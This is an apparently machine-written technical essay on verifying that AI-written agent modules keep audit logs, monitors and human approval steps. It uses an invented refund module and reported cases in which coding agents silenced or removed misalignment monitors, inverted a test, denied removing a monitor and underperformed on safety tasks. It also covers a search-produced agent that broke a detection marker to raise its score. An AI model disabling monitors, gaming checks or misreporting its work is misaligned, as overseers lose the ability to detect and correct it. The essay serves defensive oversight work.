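# Checking that AI-written agent modules keep their logs, monitors and approval steps

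## What the hooks are and how AI-written modules come to carry them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on files, services or people as well as produce text. On each turn, the model writes out some reasoning and a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens. *GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for a system whose agents write and test mobile network software, and most coding agents work in much the same way. Coding agents are already widely used. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues counted 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions in a sample of June 2026 activity on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

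An agent's harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, calls the tools and holds the permissions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) defines it as the layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) calls it a "scaffold". Much of a harness exists to get work done, but some of it lets people oversee that work. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) lists approvals, permissions and logs among a harness's functions, along with memory and scheduling. The oversight code is often in the same files as the code that does the work.

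An oversight hook is a point in this software that writes an audit record, feeds a monitor or waits for a person's approval. An audit log is the lasting record of what the agent did. For example, each time a file-management agent deletes a file, the harness stores the time, the path and the reason, so an investigator can reconstruct the deletion months later. A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads the agent's activity and alerts people to trouble. It might read every command a coding agent runs and page the security team when one opens a password file. An approval step holds the action itself, so an email that an agent drafts to a customer stays in a queue until an employee accepts or rejects it. All three kinds of hook guard effects, meaning actions with consequences outside the program, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file.

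### Where a hook can sit

The simplest place for a hook is the module's own code, where the function that deletes the file also contains a line that writes the record. This hook can record any information available to the function, including the reason for the deletion, and takes one line to add. But because it is part of the function, anyone who rewrites the function also rewrites the hook.

A hook can also sit in the framework that calls the module, as it does in GENESIS, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code exposes 29 events to which a developer can attach a script, and GENESIS attaches scripts to five of them. One script runs after each tool call and saves the call and its result to an event log. Another inspects each call before it runs and can block it before it reaches a radio. The scripts run outside the model's reasoning and take up none of its context.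 Aghayev and colleagues describe the blocking scripts as non-bypassable, which is fair for tool calls that go through the framework but less clear for what happens inside a call. If the agent writes a program and starts it with a single command, that program can send a hundred network requests while the framework registers one event. The scripts also depend on a settings file, and an agent with permission to edit that file can detach them. Frameworks differ in which events they expose and how they block an action, so a team that moves its agent to another framework has to rebuild these hooks.

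The remaining place for the hooks is a separate process, such as a payment gateway that holds the only credentials, logs each payment and requests approval itself. The module can't bypass the gateway because it has no other way to pay. However, the gateway receives only what the module sends, which includes the amount and the account but perhaps not the reason for the payment.

### How AI systems produce harness code

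A generated module is a part of a harness that an AI system wrote or rewrote. The more common way to get one is to ask a coding agent for a change, such as making a tool retry when a service times out. The agent edits the code and submits a pull request, a bundle of changes that others can review and merge. The request seldom mentions logs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents in open-source projects. It found written instructions for 1,308 of them, and only 61 of those included any instruction about logging. Agents followed the logging instruction in 5 of 15 cases when it was in the task description, and in 3 of 36 cases when the project's general instruction file asked for new logs, although some agents may never have received that file. The samples are small, and the study counted ordinary logging statements,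 which are mostly for debugging, but a sentence in the prompt still looks like weak protection for an audit record.

The other way is automated search. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, describe the common pattern, in which a program proposes changes to the harness, runs the variants on tasks, scores them, and selects one for the next round. Developers have an incentive to do this because the harness can matter as much as the model. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

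Their own system, Meta-Harness, makes the objective explicit. Take a fixed model and a distribution of tasks x. Running the model in a harness H on a task produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of prompts, tool calls and outputs, and a reward function r scores it. The search looks for

H* = the harness H that maximises the expected value of r(τ, x).

In each round, a coding agent (Claude Code in the experiments) looks through the source code, scores and execution traces of earlier candidates, which are stored in a directory. It hypothesizes why they failed and writes new harnesses, each a single Python file with its own prompts, memory and control logic. A program checks that each candidate has the expected interface, tests the valid ones on the tasks, and stores the results in the directory for the next round. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Claude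 Opus 4.6 passed 76.4% of the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2 with a harness found by the search, compared with 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from.

Other systems vary the rule for keeping a candidate. *StarHarness* (2026) applies the idea to enterprise environments with a loop that measures a baseline score, makes one bounded change and tries it on a single task. If the result on that task stays the same, the loop rejects the change without a full evaluation. Otherwise, it keeps the change only if the score improves. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) replaces its best harness whenever a new one scores higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose record is covered in the next section, keeps a pool of coding agents that rewrite their own code.

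Systems also differ in how much the search may edit. Wei and colleagues separate systems that confine edits to particular tools or modules from systems that open the whole repository to editing, including control loops, error recovery and the execution hooks themselves. Under their framework, a candidate may not alter the final scoring or the records that determine the score. That rule does not protect an audit log that plays no part in the score. For robots, they also recommend keeping emergency stops and authorization checks outside the editable part.

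### Why a score or a functional test misses a lost hook

Suppose two harnesses are identical except that one no longer writes audit records. Both solve the same tasks with the same results. If the reward depends only on those results, both have the same expected score, so the search's selection by score does not favor the one that writes records.

A search that scores only task performance often favors a harness without the hooks. A benchmark run has no employee on hand to approve anything, so a harness with a working approval step may wait until the task times out and score zero. Calls to a log or a monitor take time and can fail. Meta-Harness can also treat the amount of text the model has to read as a second objective alongside accuracy, which counts against any hook that adds to the prompt. These points follow from the form of the objective, not from the Meta-Harness experiments, which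 measured task performance.

Better statistics do not help. Wei and colleagues derive a strict rule for accepting a new harness, using fresh test tasks in every round. With losses between 0 and 1, at most K candidates in each of T rounds, and m fresh tasks per round, the following holds for all comparisons at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

true change in loss ≤ measured change in loss + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

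The rule accepts a candidate only if the right-hand side is negative. With two candidates a round, 20 rounds, 1,000 tasks and δ of 5%, the square root is about 0.12, so the measured loss must fall by more than 0.12. A harness with no audit log can meet this demanding standard because every term in the rule depends on the loss that the evaluator defines. Using more tasks makes the estimate of that loss more precise, but the loss still doesn't account for the missing log.

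Functional tests have a similar gap. They feed the code an input and check the output, so a payment test passes if the customer receives the right amount, even if nothing recorded the payment. Ouatiti and colleagues note that poor logging easily escapes automated checks because it rarely breaks the build, the automatic compile-and-test run that new code must pass. Many test suites also replace the monitor and the approval service with stand-ins that accept everything.

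Even mutation testing, the standard way of testing a test suite, can fail to reveal that no test checks the audit records. It plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and checks whether any test then fails. A fault that no test catches points to a weak spot in the suite. The *Maven Quick Start* for PIT, a mutation testing tool for Java, says that by default PIT plants no faults in lines that call any of four common logging packages. This is sensible for debugging messages, since few people want a test for each one. But a team that writes its audit records through one of those packages could get a perfect mutation score from a suite that never checks a record. The team can switch the filter off, and by default the filter does not cover an audit writer in its own package.

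### A refund module and its rewrite

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds through the following module. The module writes an audit record before and after each payment, sends an event to a monitor, and needs a person's approval for any amount above $100.

```
def refund(order, amount, reason):
    audit.write("refund_requested", order, amount, reason)
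    approver = None
    if amount > 100:
        approver = approvals.wait(order, amount, reason)  # error if rejected
    result = payments.refund(order, amount)
    audit.write("refund_done", order, amount, approver, result.id)
    monitor.send("refund", order, amount, result.id)
    return result
```

The first record is there in case the program crashes between the payment and the second record. The log then still holds a request without an outcome, and someone can follow it up.

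The shop then asks a coding agent to speed up the refunds that pile up at the end of the day. The agent leaves the old function alone and adds a batch route that calls the payment client directly:

```
def refund_batch(items):
    return run_in_parallel(
        lambda i: payments.refund(i.order, i.amount), items)
```

The new code does what the shop asked, sending fifty refunds in the time one used to take, but a $900 refund in a batch now goes out with no record, event or approval. The old tests still pass, and so does a new test that checks whether fifty customers got their money. A reviewer who searches the file for `audit.write` still finds both calls where they always were.

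### Bypass, silence and degrade

The batch route is a bypass: an effect takes a path that does not contain the hook. A module can lose a hook in two other ways. To silence a hook is to let it run while nothing reaches its reader, and to degrade it is to let something through that is too poor to use. In the refund module each loss could take a single line:

```
payments.refund(order, 900)       # bypass: no hook on this path
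monitor = NullMonitor()           # silence: send() runs, discards the event
audit.write("refund_done")        # degrade: no order, amount or approver
```

Approval steps fit the same scheme, though less obviously. An approval call that returns "approved" from a default setting, without asking anyone, is a silenced hook. If the approval step asks an employee "Approve 50 refunds?" without giving amounts or names, it has run, but the employee's answer is worth little.

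The distinction is useful because the three losses are found in different places. A reviewer can find a bypass in the code by tracing every route that leads to the payment call. Silence may not be visible in the code, because the hook is called correctly and the fault may be in a configuration file, but whoever reads the events can see that they have stopped arriving. Degraded records arrive on time and in the right number, so people discover what is missing only when they try to answer a question with them. The categories overlap somewhat, since a monitor that receives one event in twenty has a degraded view of the agent and is also silent for the other nineteen.

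### Accident, side effect and intent

Modules sometimes lose hooks by accident. The agent that wrote the batch route may have taken the shortest path to the payment client without recognizing that the lines around the original call mattered. Cleanup is another likely cause. One project in the logging study tells agents to use logging statements for debugging and remove them before committing code. An agent that cannot distinguish a debugging message from an audit record could remove both.

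A module can also lose a hook as a side effect of optimisation. For example, a search might try a variant without the slow approval step and keep it because it scores higher. This can happen even if the search doesn't represent the approval step as an obstacle, or represent it at all. A model may also remove a hook on purpose, because the hook prevents it from reaching its goal or would expose what it is doing.

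A check should not depend on knowing which of these happened, because the shop is out $900 without an approval in every case. The cause is also hard to establish, even for the model's developer with full access to its reasoning. After two of its agents weakened their own monitoring in October 2026, OpenAI was still trying to determine whether they were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. It is much easier to establish how the code changed, and Wang and colleagues require that their categories of harmful harness edits be decidable from observable differences between the old and new versions, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit improved its score. One of their examples is a two-line edit, in the middle of harmless ones, that overwrites a measured accuracy with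 1.0 before the program saves it. This edit counts as harmful whatever the reason for it, because the saved number no longer matches the measured result.

The verdict on a module can ignore why a hook is missing, but the motive matters for what people do next. If the removal was accidental, it may be enough to restore the hook and add a test. If it was deliberate, there is reason to doubt everything else the same model wrote. Whoever builds the check has to allow for deliberate removal, because an author who wants to remove a hook will look for a version that passes, and a check that works well against careless edits may do badly against that author.

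## What AI-written code has done to logs and monitors so far

OpenAI has disclosed two cases on its Alignment Research Blog in which its own coding agents disabled an oversight hook, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The cases happened three days apart in October 2026. In both, the hook was a misalignment monitor, a program that watches AI systems for behavior that goes against what people want from them. Both agents were doing ordinary programming, and neither case led to a break-in at another company.

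### Alerts with no recipients

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks (test problems for AI models) from feedback employees had posted in Slack. To prevent leaks, the researcher told the agent not to send any Slack messages, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). The job later stopped because the monitor could not save its findings to a database. The agent lacked the necessary permissions, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio*, so the researcher asked it to save the findings somewhere else and rerun the job.

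The agent passed the repair to a subagent, a second agent that it starts and directs. A working monitor would send automatic alerts to the security team. Both agents at first concluded that the researcher's rule about messages did not cover these alerts, and the subagent warned against silencing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The first agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The subagent emptied the lists of recipients and changed the code so that it would save results only if the alerts were off. Afterwards the first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

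The monitor ran and saved its findings intact in the audit log, but no alert reached the security team. A test that gives the monitor a bad transcript and checks for a saved finding would still pass.

The agent applied the researcher's rule about one Slack search to a different piece of work, the alerts, possibly much later in the session. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports 82 messages of conversation between the original request and the repair, but Mynavi News describes the 82 as messages that the agent processed.

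### A monitor that the reference code did not have

On October 6, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy a serving path, the code through which a program handles requests, from a reference pull request into the user's own code. The user wanted to keep the existing tools unchanged, and another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily. According to Marcus Williams, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, Astra took the lack of a monitor in the reference code as a reason to remove the user's.

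When Astra delegated the migration to a subagent, it softened the warning to an instruction to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then treated this as permission to drop the monitoring, and the migration removed the monitor's settings and the code that connected it to the program.

It also inverted a test. The old test failed if the monitor was missing, and the new one fails if the monitor is present. With invented names, the change amounts to this:

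```
assert "monitor" in serving.config        # before
assert "monitor" not in serving.config    # after
```

Replacing the old test makes the loss of the monitor harder to notice and undo. If the agent had only deleted the monitor, the old test would have failed and someone might have asked why. With the new test, the whole suite passes, and it will fail if a developer later restores the monitor.

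Astra reported that the migration was complete and did not mention the monitor. According to Mynavi News, it had recognized that the new code would leave out monitoring and judged the result favorably. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra replied, "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. The word "enabled" might make the answer technically defensible, but OpenAI treats the answer as false.

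The Astra case is a bypass because requests now take a path with no monitor, much as the refunds did in the shop's batch route. OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. It rated neither as P0, its highest severity level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. No automatic system stopped either run.

OpenAI has also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. The agents themselves were still monitored, but the software they started was not. A reviewer who compares the old and new versions of a module could miss this kind of bypass, because the module may not have changed. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI does not require monitoring when it evaluates weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, so an agent that reuses such a setup for a stronger model could leave that model unmonitored. OpenAI is working on a system to terminate launched workloads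 that lack the required monitoring.

### Literal reading or evasion

OpenAI said of the two agents that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," but it has suggested two possibilities. The agents may have followed instructions overzealously without understanding why monitoring matters, according to The Korea Times's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI calls this "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Or the models may tend to evade misalignment monitoring in particular, and to look for reasons to justify doing so.

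The benign reading is fairly plausible. Each agent had an instruction that, read broadly enough, called for removing the monitor, and the monitor also blocked the agent from finishing the job. Sol's pipeline had stopped because of it, and code that matches a reference without a monitor will fail a test that requires one. An agent trying only to finish the migration would have had a reason to change that test, so the inverted test is weaker evidence of evasion than it first appears.

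The agents' reasoning is harder to explain this way. Sol had the sensible interpretation, and a subagent argued for it, but Sol abandoned it. Astra had a plain prohibition but passed on a version that allowed the removal. Both reinterpretations led to less monitoring, but OpenAI reported these cases for that reason. An incident report would not include agents that misread their instructions in the opposite direction and sent a few unnecessary alerts. Astra's denial also suggests evasion, although a model might misreport its work for other reasons, such as to make the job look complete.

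OpenAI plans to investigate with paired evaluations, repeated runs from the same point, and probes of the models' internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). A paired evaluation could, for example, run the same migration with a monitor missing from the reference code and then with a performance counter missing. An over-literal agent should drop the monitor about as often as the counter. Repeated runs from just before Sol's reversal would show whether the reversal was a fluke or what the model usually does.

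Another OpenAI report on Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, provides some indirect evidence from a coding evaluation with matched tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when OpenAI framed the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it framed them as capabilities research. This is some evidence that the model treats safety work differently even when the work is much the same, which over-literal reading alone would not predict. Williams said that OpenAI had no evidence of a strategy behind the gap. His simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks sketchy and doesn't want to refuse openly. The result is about effort on research tasks, so it doesn't settle why two agents disabled monitors.

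### A logging change that raised the score

The OpenAI agents were carrying out requests. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an automated search that selects coding agents by their scores. In one experiment, it produced an agent that raised its score by changing a log. The previous section considered a log that does not affect the score, so the search does not select for agents that keep it. In this experiment the score depended on the log, and an agent could score higher by breaking it.

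In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked the system to fix a fault in the model it ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the harness inserted special markers whenever a tool ran, and a checking function searched the model's plain text for them. Any markers found there meant that the model had imitated a tool call.

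The researchers scored each agent on three tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs in real projects. On each task, an agent earned one point if the check found no imitated calls, and could then earn a second if every call to the model used a tool. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

The search ran for 150 iterations. Node 114, one of the agents it generated, reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Reduced to a single field, the edit looks like this:

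```
output.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: tool_name})             # before
output.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name}})  # after
```

The new record has no text markers, so the check no longer detected imitated calls, even though the underlying fault was still there. A reviewer could easily take the change for a cleanup, because the record still contains the tool's name, input and result, and a comment in the new code describes it as a structured format that replaces text markers.

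This is also a case of silence if the checking function reads the log, though a person reading the same log would have lost very little. Whether a format change destroys a hook therefore depends on who or what reads the records, and the module's own code may not show that.

Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, without gaming the check. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls to detect imitations better. They then tried various remedies, such as deleting an imitated call from the output when no tool had run. If the points were all-or-nothing, a score of 1.67 means that node 96 missed one point on one of the three tasks. The search still ranked it below node 114, which had defeated the detector. The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high scorers when it picks parents for new agents, so node 114 was more likely to pass on its code.

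Node 114's edit may not have been a deliberate trick. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent (they saw this kind of gaming more often when the functions were visible), so it might have changed the format for tidiness. The search would have rewarded the change either way. This was also a single run with an older model, and the markers were research instrumentation, not an audit log.

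### Records missing from new code

Most generated modules come from plainer requests than these. The best evidence on that kind of work concerns ordinary logging statements in open-source projects. Ouatiti and colleagues found that developers seldom give agents instructions about logging. They also compared the 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from the same 81 projects. Each project had at least ten pull requests of each kind and used mainly Python, Java or JavaScript/TypeScript.

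The researchers used text patterns to find logging statements. For Python, the pattern matches a name such as `logger` followed by a dot, a level such as `info` or `error`, and an opening bracket, so a changed line that contains `logger.info("refund sent")` counts as a logging change. In a manual check of 380 sets of code changes, 96% of the lines the patterns flagged were logging statements (precision), and the patterns found 94% of all the logging statements (recall). This is good accuracy for standard logging, but the patterns can miss a project's own logging functions. They would miss both `audit.write` and `monitor.send` in the refund module.

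For each project, let a be the share of agent pull requests that changed any logging statement, and h the same share for humans. The comparison score is

a / (a + h),

which is 0.5 when the two shares are equal and lower when agents change logging less often. Four projects had no logging changes at all. Of the other 77, 45 (58.4%) scored below 0.5 and 29 scored above it. The median was 0.45, which corresponds to agents changing logging about 16% less often than humans in a typical project. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019) but modest. With all the projects pooled, 20.7% of agent pull requests changed logging, compared with about 23% of human ones.

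This count includes additions, edits and deletions. Agents that change logging less often may be leaving log lines out of new code, but they may also be deleting fewer old ones, which would be good for an audit log. Agents also tend to make smaller changes than humans do, and smaller changes are less likely to include a log line.

What the agents log may matter more than how often they log. They place error messages much as humans do, but they record normal operation less. Humans logged more inside loops in 32.5% of the projects, and a manual inspection suggested that humans write more confirmations such as "operation completed". An audit log consists largely of such confirmations, including the `refund_done` record, which an agent that logs only failures would leave out. The text patterns cannot distinguish a new path with no record, which is a bypass, from a record that lacks the necessary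 context, which is degraded.

Ouatiti and colleagues also report that agents fail to comply with constructive logging requests 67% of the time. This figure seems to rest on the 15 requests in task descriptions, two of which asked for logs to be removed rather than added or improved. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 85%. Including requests for new logs in projects' instruction files raises the failure rate to 84%. More specific wording did not obviously help. Agents met three of the 11 requests that named particular files, log levels or frameworks, and two of the four vague ones.

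The study also followed each logging statement that an agent introduced, from its first commit to the merged version. It classed later edits as human or bot by the account that committed them, so an edit that a developer made with an agent's help may count as human. Humans made 72.5% of the later edits, compared with 99.5% in human pull requests. Ouatiti and colleagues describe these people as "silent janitors" who repair the agents' logging without complaint, though calling the edits repairs is an interpretation, since the study counted any later edit. Agents' logging doesn't seem to need more repair than people's. Later commits revised the logging in 77.2% of the agent pull requests that introduced some, and in 81.6% of the human ones.

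The review comments are more worrying for oversight, because only 2.2% of agent pull requests received any comment about logging. That is about the same share as for human pull requests, but bots wrote three quarters of the logging comments on the agent ones. Ordinary reviewers will probably not point out that a new module is missing an audit record. The agents in this study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

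### Removing more than the developers did

Developers also have good reasons to remove logs, which cost money to store and can expose private data. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 14,931 logging changes from 240 Python and Java projects and classified 1,564 of them (10.5%) as removals. They confirmed 735 of these by hand. The most common reason was to simplify or refactor the code (227 cases), and 17 removals protected sensitive information.

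They used these to build LogRem, a set of 387 tasks for coding agents. Each task gives the agent a source file and a description of the original change's purpose. The agent is told to remove at least one piece of logging code, but not which or how much. Yuan and colleagues compared the agent's edit with the change the project's developers had merged. They tested eight combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna.

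Nearly all the results were valid code, with 95.6% to 100% passing a basic language check. But only 11.1% to 19.6% removed the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone. In 49.9% to 64.9% of the tasks, depending on the combination, the agent removed logging that the developers had kept. Results also varied with the type of removal. These are averages over the eight combinations:

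| Type of removal | Tasks | Removed the same logging | Also left unrelated code alone | Extra removals per task | Missed removals per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual log statements | 279 | 28.7% | 19.4% | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| Logging setup and configuration | 49 | 62.8% | 11.7% | 0.27 | 1.22 |
| Replacing logs with something else | 59 | 14.8% | 5.9% | 1.89 | 2.17 |

In one task, the developer had removed a warning that a program could not find a particular security library, because some systems normally don't have it. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 instead kept that warning and deleted log lines from some nearby version checks. Both the developer's edit and Claude Code's left working code with fewer log lines.

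Yuan and colleagues point out that the merged change is not the only valid answer and that the agents had to guess at a decision the developers made with more information, so these numbers should not be read as error rates. When the agents also received the commit message and any available discussion, the share that removed exactly the same logging as the developers rose from 26.1% to 42.4% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.9% to 49.9% for OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study did not give the tasks to human programmers, who might also have struggled with the short descriptions.

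The extra removals still matter for audit logs, because a request to reduce noise in a file often leads to the loss of some records that its developers wanted to keep. Deleting the only record of an effect creates a bypass. Removing the logging configuration can silence a hook, because the calls may still run but their output goes nowhere. Replacing a log call with a printed message can also silence it if the person who relies on the log never looks at the program's screen output.

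### How often hooks disappear

None of this evidence shows how often generated modules lose oversight hooks. OpenAI reported two cases in detail and several unmonitored launches, but the accounts of its report do not include the number of coding jobs its agents ran in that period. The Darwin Gödel Machine result is one example from one run. The two logging studies include the totals needed to calculate rates, but they count ordinary log statements, and every LogRem task begins with a request to remove some.

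Incident counts also depend on people noticing the loss and choosing to report it, so a module that silences its own alerts is less likely to be counted than one that crashes. Shared definitions would help somewhat. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise an operator's controls, The Vanguard USA reported. It is debatable whether the Sol case fits this definition, because the agent justified its action by citing an instruction from the researcher.

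A team could estimate how often its own generated changes lose hooks by sampling changes to modules with hooks and checking whether each hook survived. The sample would need to be large. If each change independently has probability p of losing a hook, the chance of finding no losses in n changes is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that finds every hook intact in 300 changes can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If it merges 1,000 such changes a month, it could still be losing up to about ten hooks a month.

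## Stating which hooks must survive a change

Before a team can measure how often its generated changes lose hooks, it has to define what it means for a hook to survive. "Keep the logging" doesn't specify which log lines count, what each must contain, who must receive it, or whether it must come before or after the action. The shop's batch route arguably kept the logging, since both `audit.write` calls are still in the file, but two reviewers could disagree about that and have no way to settle it.

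Vague wording also leaves room for a coding agent to reinterpret it. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an agent turned a ban on disabling the monitor into an instruction to keep monitoring "as appropriate". A more precise requirement is "every request this code handles reaches the monitor, and the monitor's alerts reach the security team". A test can send twenty requests, count what arrives at the other end, and fail if anything is missing.

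### The hook inventory

A hook inventory is a table of such requirements. It lists the records, monitor events and approvals that each class of effect requires. For each of these hooks, it gives the required fields, the recipient, and whether the action should stop if the hook breaks (failing closed) or go ahead without it (failing open).

The best starting point for the inventory is the harness's permissions. If the harness holds a credential for the payment service, it can issue refunds, whether or not any function currently does so. An inventory based on existing functions would include `refund` but not a batch route that nobody has written yet.

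For refunds, the shop's inventory could look like this:

| When | Hook | Required fields | Recipient | If the hook fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every refund | Request record | Request ID, order, amount, reason | Audit log, which finance reads | Do not pay |
| Before a refund above $100 | Approval step | Request ID, order, amount, reason; then the answer and the approver's name | An employee on the approver list | Do not pay |
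| After a rejection | Rejection record | Request ID, approver | Audit log | Block further refunds on the order |
| After every refund | Outcome record | Request ID, order, amount, payment ID, and the approver if there was one | Audit log | Start no new refunds and alert finance |
| After every refund | Monitor event | Request ID, order, amount, payment ID | Fraud monitor, which alerts the duty manager | Retry for 10 minutes, then start no new refunds |

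This table includes requirements that the original module doesn't meet, because filling it in exposes faults in that module. The module has no request ID, so if a customer gets two $40 refunds on the same order, nobody can tell which request belongs to which payment. It also doesn't record rejections, so when an employee says no, the log shows a request with no outcome, the same as after a crash.

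The last column exposes another fault in the module. If the second `audit.write` raises an error, the function fails after the payment, and an agent that retries after errors would pay the customer twice. An outcome record can't fail closed in the usual sense, because the money has already gone, so the shop can only stop new refunds and tell someone.

The recipient column is there for losses like the one in OpenAI's other October case, where the alerts had no recipients.

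### Obligations on a trace

An execution trace is the ordered list of events in a run, such as records written, approvals given and payments made. A trace property is a statement that is true or false of such a list. The inventory translates into these properties fairly directly:

```
For every payment p:
  before p:  a request record with p's request ID, order and amount
  before p, if the amount is above $100:
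             an acceptance from a listed approver, for the same ID and amount
  within 1 minute after p:
             an outcome record with all its required fields
  within 10 minutes after p:
             confirmation from the monitor that the event arrived
  no other payment has p's request ID

For every rejection:
  within 1 minute:  a rejection record with the request ID and approver

For every outcome record:
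  before it: a payment with the same request ID, amount and payment ID
```

The approval line is still rather coarse, and the section on testing approval steps splits it into four clauses, B1 to B4.

None of these properties refers to a function or a file, so they apply to code that nobody foresaw. When the batch route sends a $900 refund, the trace contains a payment with no request record before it, so the first property is false. A better batch route could satisfy the properties and still be faster than the original by writing fifty request records, waiting for approval of the large refunds, and then paying all fifty in parallel.

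The payments in the trace must come from a source other than the module's own log, such as the payment provider's statement. A payment made through a bypass leaves no entry in the log, so a check that reads only the log will miss it.

Some properties can't be decided yet when they are checked. Thirty seconds after a payment, an absent outcome record may be missing or still to come. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) handle this in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* by marking each basic fact as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows, then returns a smaller "residual" policy to check when more information arrives. For this refund, the residual might be "an outcome record for request 72 must appear by 12:01".

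Other conditions, such as whether the customer's reason justified a refund, stay unknown until a person judges them. Garg and colleagues call these conditions subjective, and they estimated how common they are in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Of its 84 clauses about transmitting health information, a program could settle every basic condition in 17, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The other 43 depend more heavily on human judgment. A team writing an inventory should probably expect something similar and mark the subjective conditions, so that no one assumes a passing test has settled them.

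### Missing, false and surplus entries

Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, work out what it means for a log to be correct. They separate the logging specification, which defines what the log should contain, from the program that writes it. For a trace τ, the specification LS gives LS(τ), the information that should be in the log for that run, whatever the program actually recorded. They write X ≤ Y when Y contains at least as much information as X. A log L is then

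complete if LS(τ) ≤ L, and sound if L ≤ LS(τ).

A complete log is missing nothing that the specification requires, and a sound log contains nothing beyond it. Suppose the agent makes two refunds, number 71 for $40 and number 72 for $900 with Kim's approval, and the specification asks for each refund's number, amount and approver. Four possible logs would come out as follows:

| Log | Complete | Sound |
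|---|---|---|
| 71, $40 | No | Yes |
| 71, $40; 72, $900, Kim; 73, $60 | Yes | No |
| 71, $40; 72, $90, Kim | No | No |
| 71, $40; 72, $900, Kim; "database restarted" | Yes | No |

Refund 73 never happened, so that log is false. The restart in the last row did happen, but the log is still unsound because nobody asked for it to be logged. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues are this strict because excessive logging slows systems down and produces logs that nobody reads. For oversight, though, a false entry is much worse than a surplus one, so a team should count the two separately.

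Losing an audit hook usually makes the log incomplete. A generated module can also make the log unsound. For example, it might write `refund_done` before calling the payment service to save time. If the payment then fails, the log contains a refund that the customer never received.

The specification can depend on what happened earlier in the run. The paper's main example comes from hospitals, where a doctor in an emergency can "break the glass" to open records that are normally off limits. The hospital wants a log of every patient file the doctor reads afterwards. In slightly simplified notation:

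log read(u, d) at time t if user u reads d at t, d is a patient file, and u broke the glass at some earlier time s < t.

For rules of this form, Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adds the logging to a program automatically. It inserts a step at the start of each function the rule mentions. The step notes the call and, if the rule now applies, writes the entry. They proved for a small model language that the resulting logs are sound and complete and that the program otherwise behaves as before. They also built a version for OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. A later paper, *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021), extends the rules to cover events that have not happened. A shop would need a rule of this kind to flag large refunds that had no approval.

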